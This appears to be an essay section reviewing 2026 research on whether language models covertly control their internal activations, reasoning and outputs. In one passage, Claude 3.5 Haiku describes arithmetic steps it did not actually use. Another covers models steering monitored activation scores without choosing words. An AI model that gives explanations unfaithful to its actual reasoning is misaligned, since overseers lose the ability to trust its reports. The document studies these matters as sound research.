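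Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested Lindsey's objection by separating the model that writes from the model whose activity determines the score. Each of five models wrote sentences to raise or lower scores based on its own activity and on that of the other four. There were 42 scores, most of which the experimenters had designed to be hard to guess from the text. On a scale where 100 points cover 98% of ordinary sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points in 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. Both moved the other models' scores by similar amounts. A model can therefore learn from the scores alone which sentences move them as intended, without access to its own activity.

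In a second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns, so the model wrote nothing. They told ten models to raise or lower the score, and compared the models' activity after real scores and after random ones. By the last turn, the gap in scores between the two instructions was larger with real scores than with random ones by 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. In the other seven models, this difference was within 0.2 points of zero.

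The instruction alone cannot explain these differences, because it was the same with real and random scores. The three models seem to use information about their own activity to change it, without choosing any words. This is the best evidence so far for covert control in language models, though the effects are very small. Baldelli and colleagues caution that random scores might affect the models differently under the two instructions. As with the rats that saw the effects of their brain activity on a display, the experimenters measured the internal state and gave the models the result.

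### Disturbing a thought

A better test would be to disturb the state and see whether the model restores it. Suppose a model has to think of aquariums throughout a sentence, and its representation of the word has a strength of 0.3. The experimenters subtract 0.2 from it at one layer for ten tokens. If the instruction has only marked the word, the layers above should show a strength of about 0.1. If the model monitors and corrects the representation, those layers should retrieve more of it, bringing the strength back towards 0.3.

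Recovery alone would not show control, because networks may compensate for many kinds of damage. The experimenters would also need to make the same change when the word is represented equally strongly for another reason, such as the sentence being about aquariums. They could also cancel the instruction halfway through. If the model restored the representation more fully when it was instructed to hold the thought, and stopped restoring it after the instruction changed, it would have the kind of control over the state that action requires.

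Correction of this kind requires the model to detect its own state. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a concept into the activity of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The models noticed and correctly named it about 20% of the time, and almost never reported one when he had inserted nothing. He also put out-of-place words, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say them. The model usually called the word an accident, but tended to accept "bread" as intended if Lindsey had also inserted a representation of bread into its earlier activity. So the model seems to compare what it has written with what it was about to write.

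*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports preliminary evidence that changes to a model's internal state alter its reports about that state. None of these experiments tests whether a model repairs a disturbance after detecting it.

Baldelli and colleagues describe a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in which almost every model made a concept more detectable when instructed to think about it. When instructed not to, the models brought it back to the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned it. This points to a simple mechanism for suppression, since a network can do this by retrieving the word less, without actively inhibiting it.

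### Reasoning in text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it. Each token they write goes back in at the first layer, so a mistake that the network detects in the late layers of one pass can affect every layer of the next. For example, a model that has written 162 as the result of dividing 1216 by 8 can multiply back, get 1296, write that something is wrong and try again. When it is ready to answer, it writes a marker that ends the reasoning. Reasoning text therefore seems to meet the requirements for action, because the model can start it in order to reach an answer, redirect it and stop it.

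The text must also affect the answer. Ji-An and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly, using mechanisms that included one for detecting sums near 92. When asked how it had done the sum, it described steps it had not used. The model gave this explanation after answering, not while working towards the answer, but the experiment shows that a model can write plausible steps that played no part in the result. Researchers can check for this by changing a number in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

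A model might also write "let me check that" only because people often write it. If it selects the check for its expected result, it should check more often where mistakes are likely or serious, and skip the check where it would be useless. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), cited by Aoki and colleagues, found that reasoning models are less able to control the content of their reasoning than the content of their final answers. This is evidence of limited control, although people can also choose their words more easily than the thoughts that lead up to them.

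Whether producing reasoning text is covert depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system is only the network, the text is an output that the network later reads, as a person reads a sum worked out on paper. If the system also includes the stored text, the whole process is internal. The second description is better when nobody else reads or responds to the text, because the text then works like inner speech, which also produces something the thinker can "hear". On that description, reasoning text is the strongest candidate for covert action in current language models.

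### Reasoning without text

Models can also do some reasoning without writing it down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a way to read the concepts a network is disposed to put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the network's activity that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the network more likely to write that token, now or later. If the activity points strongly in one of these directions, the network is disposed to write that token, even if it never does.

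When instructed to "Count to five and introspect deeply," Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the numbers, but a reading of its internal activity also showed words such as "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". The last two appear in neither the prompt nor the reply, so they were not copied from either. They track progress through the task, which a system needs to do to stop at the right time.

In another experiment, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, and the reading showed first 9 and then 7. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare such findings with human thought. They point out that models automatically count the characters in a line to predict where it will end, but that this count enters the readable representations only when the task requires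 it. A goal in the prompt can therefore move information from routine processing into a form the model can use for other purposes.

These representations also influence what the model does. While a model was reading a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then described the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. A similar test of silent arithmetic would replace the 9 with 16 and see whether the model arrives at 14.

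The silent sum has a goal and intermediate steps, but there is little evidence that the model can correct it. The most suggestive finding is that "damn" appears in the readings when a model fails to suppress a thought that the prompt forbids. This looks like an error signal, and would be one if the unwanted thought then weakened, but "damn" may only be the word the model would tend to write after such a failure.

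The number of layers also limits how many steps of silent reasoning an ordinary transformer can do. If each step takes five layers, a network with 30 layers can do at most six steps in sequence. Copying a longer sentence doesn't help, because each step still has to happen in a higher layer than the one before, and the copied words don't carry results back to the lowest layers. Dehaene and colleagues regard this lack of sustained, self-renewing activity as a key difference from the brain.

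Some experimental networks remove this limit by feeding the final vector of one pass into the next without turning it into a word, so they could reason for as long as their designers allowed. For this reasoning to be an action, a network would have to choose among internal operations and stop when it had what it needed. Repetition alone would not be enough, because a modern Hopfield network also feeds its output back without selecting anything. Choosing and stopping would be harder to establish here than in reasoning text, because researchers would have to interpret and alter vectors instead of editing sentences.

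### Whether language models lack outputs

So far, language models have served as examples of systems that predict without acting on the world. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) similarly concluded that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. They also gave reasons to think the loop might soon close.

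In a comment on the forum LessWrong, alec_tschantz argues that the loop between action and observation is in a sense already closed. A language model reads its context window, the text it takes as input, and also writes to it. Its environment is whatever else writes there, such as a human user. He adds that actions usually change the environment, which then produces the desired observations, whereas a language model writes its observations directly. But a model can also ask a question, which causes the user to supply something new.

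When a language model writes to its context, its output becomes part of its later input, but this doesn't by itself provide new evidence about the world, as overt action does for a predictive mind. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Birmingham and is equally likely to mean the city in England or the one in Alabama. If the model writes that the user means England, its later predictions will fit the text well, but it will still lack the one bit of information that separates the two cities. It could get that information by asking the user.

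How far a language model resembles a system without outputs depends on its use:

| Use | What the output changes | What the model receives next |
|---|---|---|
| Training on existing text | Nothing in the text | The next token, whatever the model predicted |
| Writing an answer | The model's later input | Its own words |
| Conversation | What the user knows and writes | The user's reply |
| Work with tools | Files, programs or websites | Results and error messages |

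Only the first use and special cases such as Baldelli and colleagues' second experiment are pure prediction. A model that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message is acting overtly. It can intervene and observe the result, as the person who enters the room can with the light and the fan. Kulveit and colleagues' 2023 description therefore no longer fits models that use tools.

They also suggested that a closed loop might give models a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. Tools alone would not produce this drive. Training on existing text rewards a model for predicting words it cannot influence, so this training never teaches it that changing the world can make a prediction come true. Later training on the results of the model's own actions could, depending on what that training rewards.

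Overt action makes a model's internal processes easier to test, though it doesn't turn them into actions either. A model with tools can often reason about a problem or run a program, much as the traveller leaving the flat can check in their mind or walk through the rooms. Suppose the model loses 1 point for reasoning, which is right 80% of the time, and 5 points for running the program, which is right 99% of the time. If a right answer earns 10 points, reasoning averages 7 points and the program 4.9. If it earns 100, reasoning averages 79 and the program 94.

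Experimenters could let the model learn from its own earlier results how often reasoning and running the program each work, and then change the value of a right answer. If the model reasoned when that was the better choice and otherwise ran the program, it would be choosing to reason because of the result it expected. If it wrote the same amount of reasoning either way, habit would be the better explanation.
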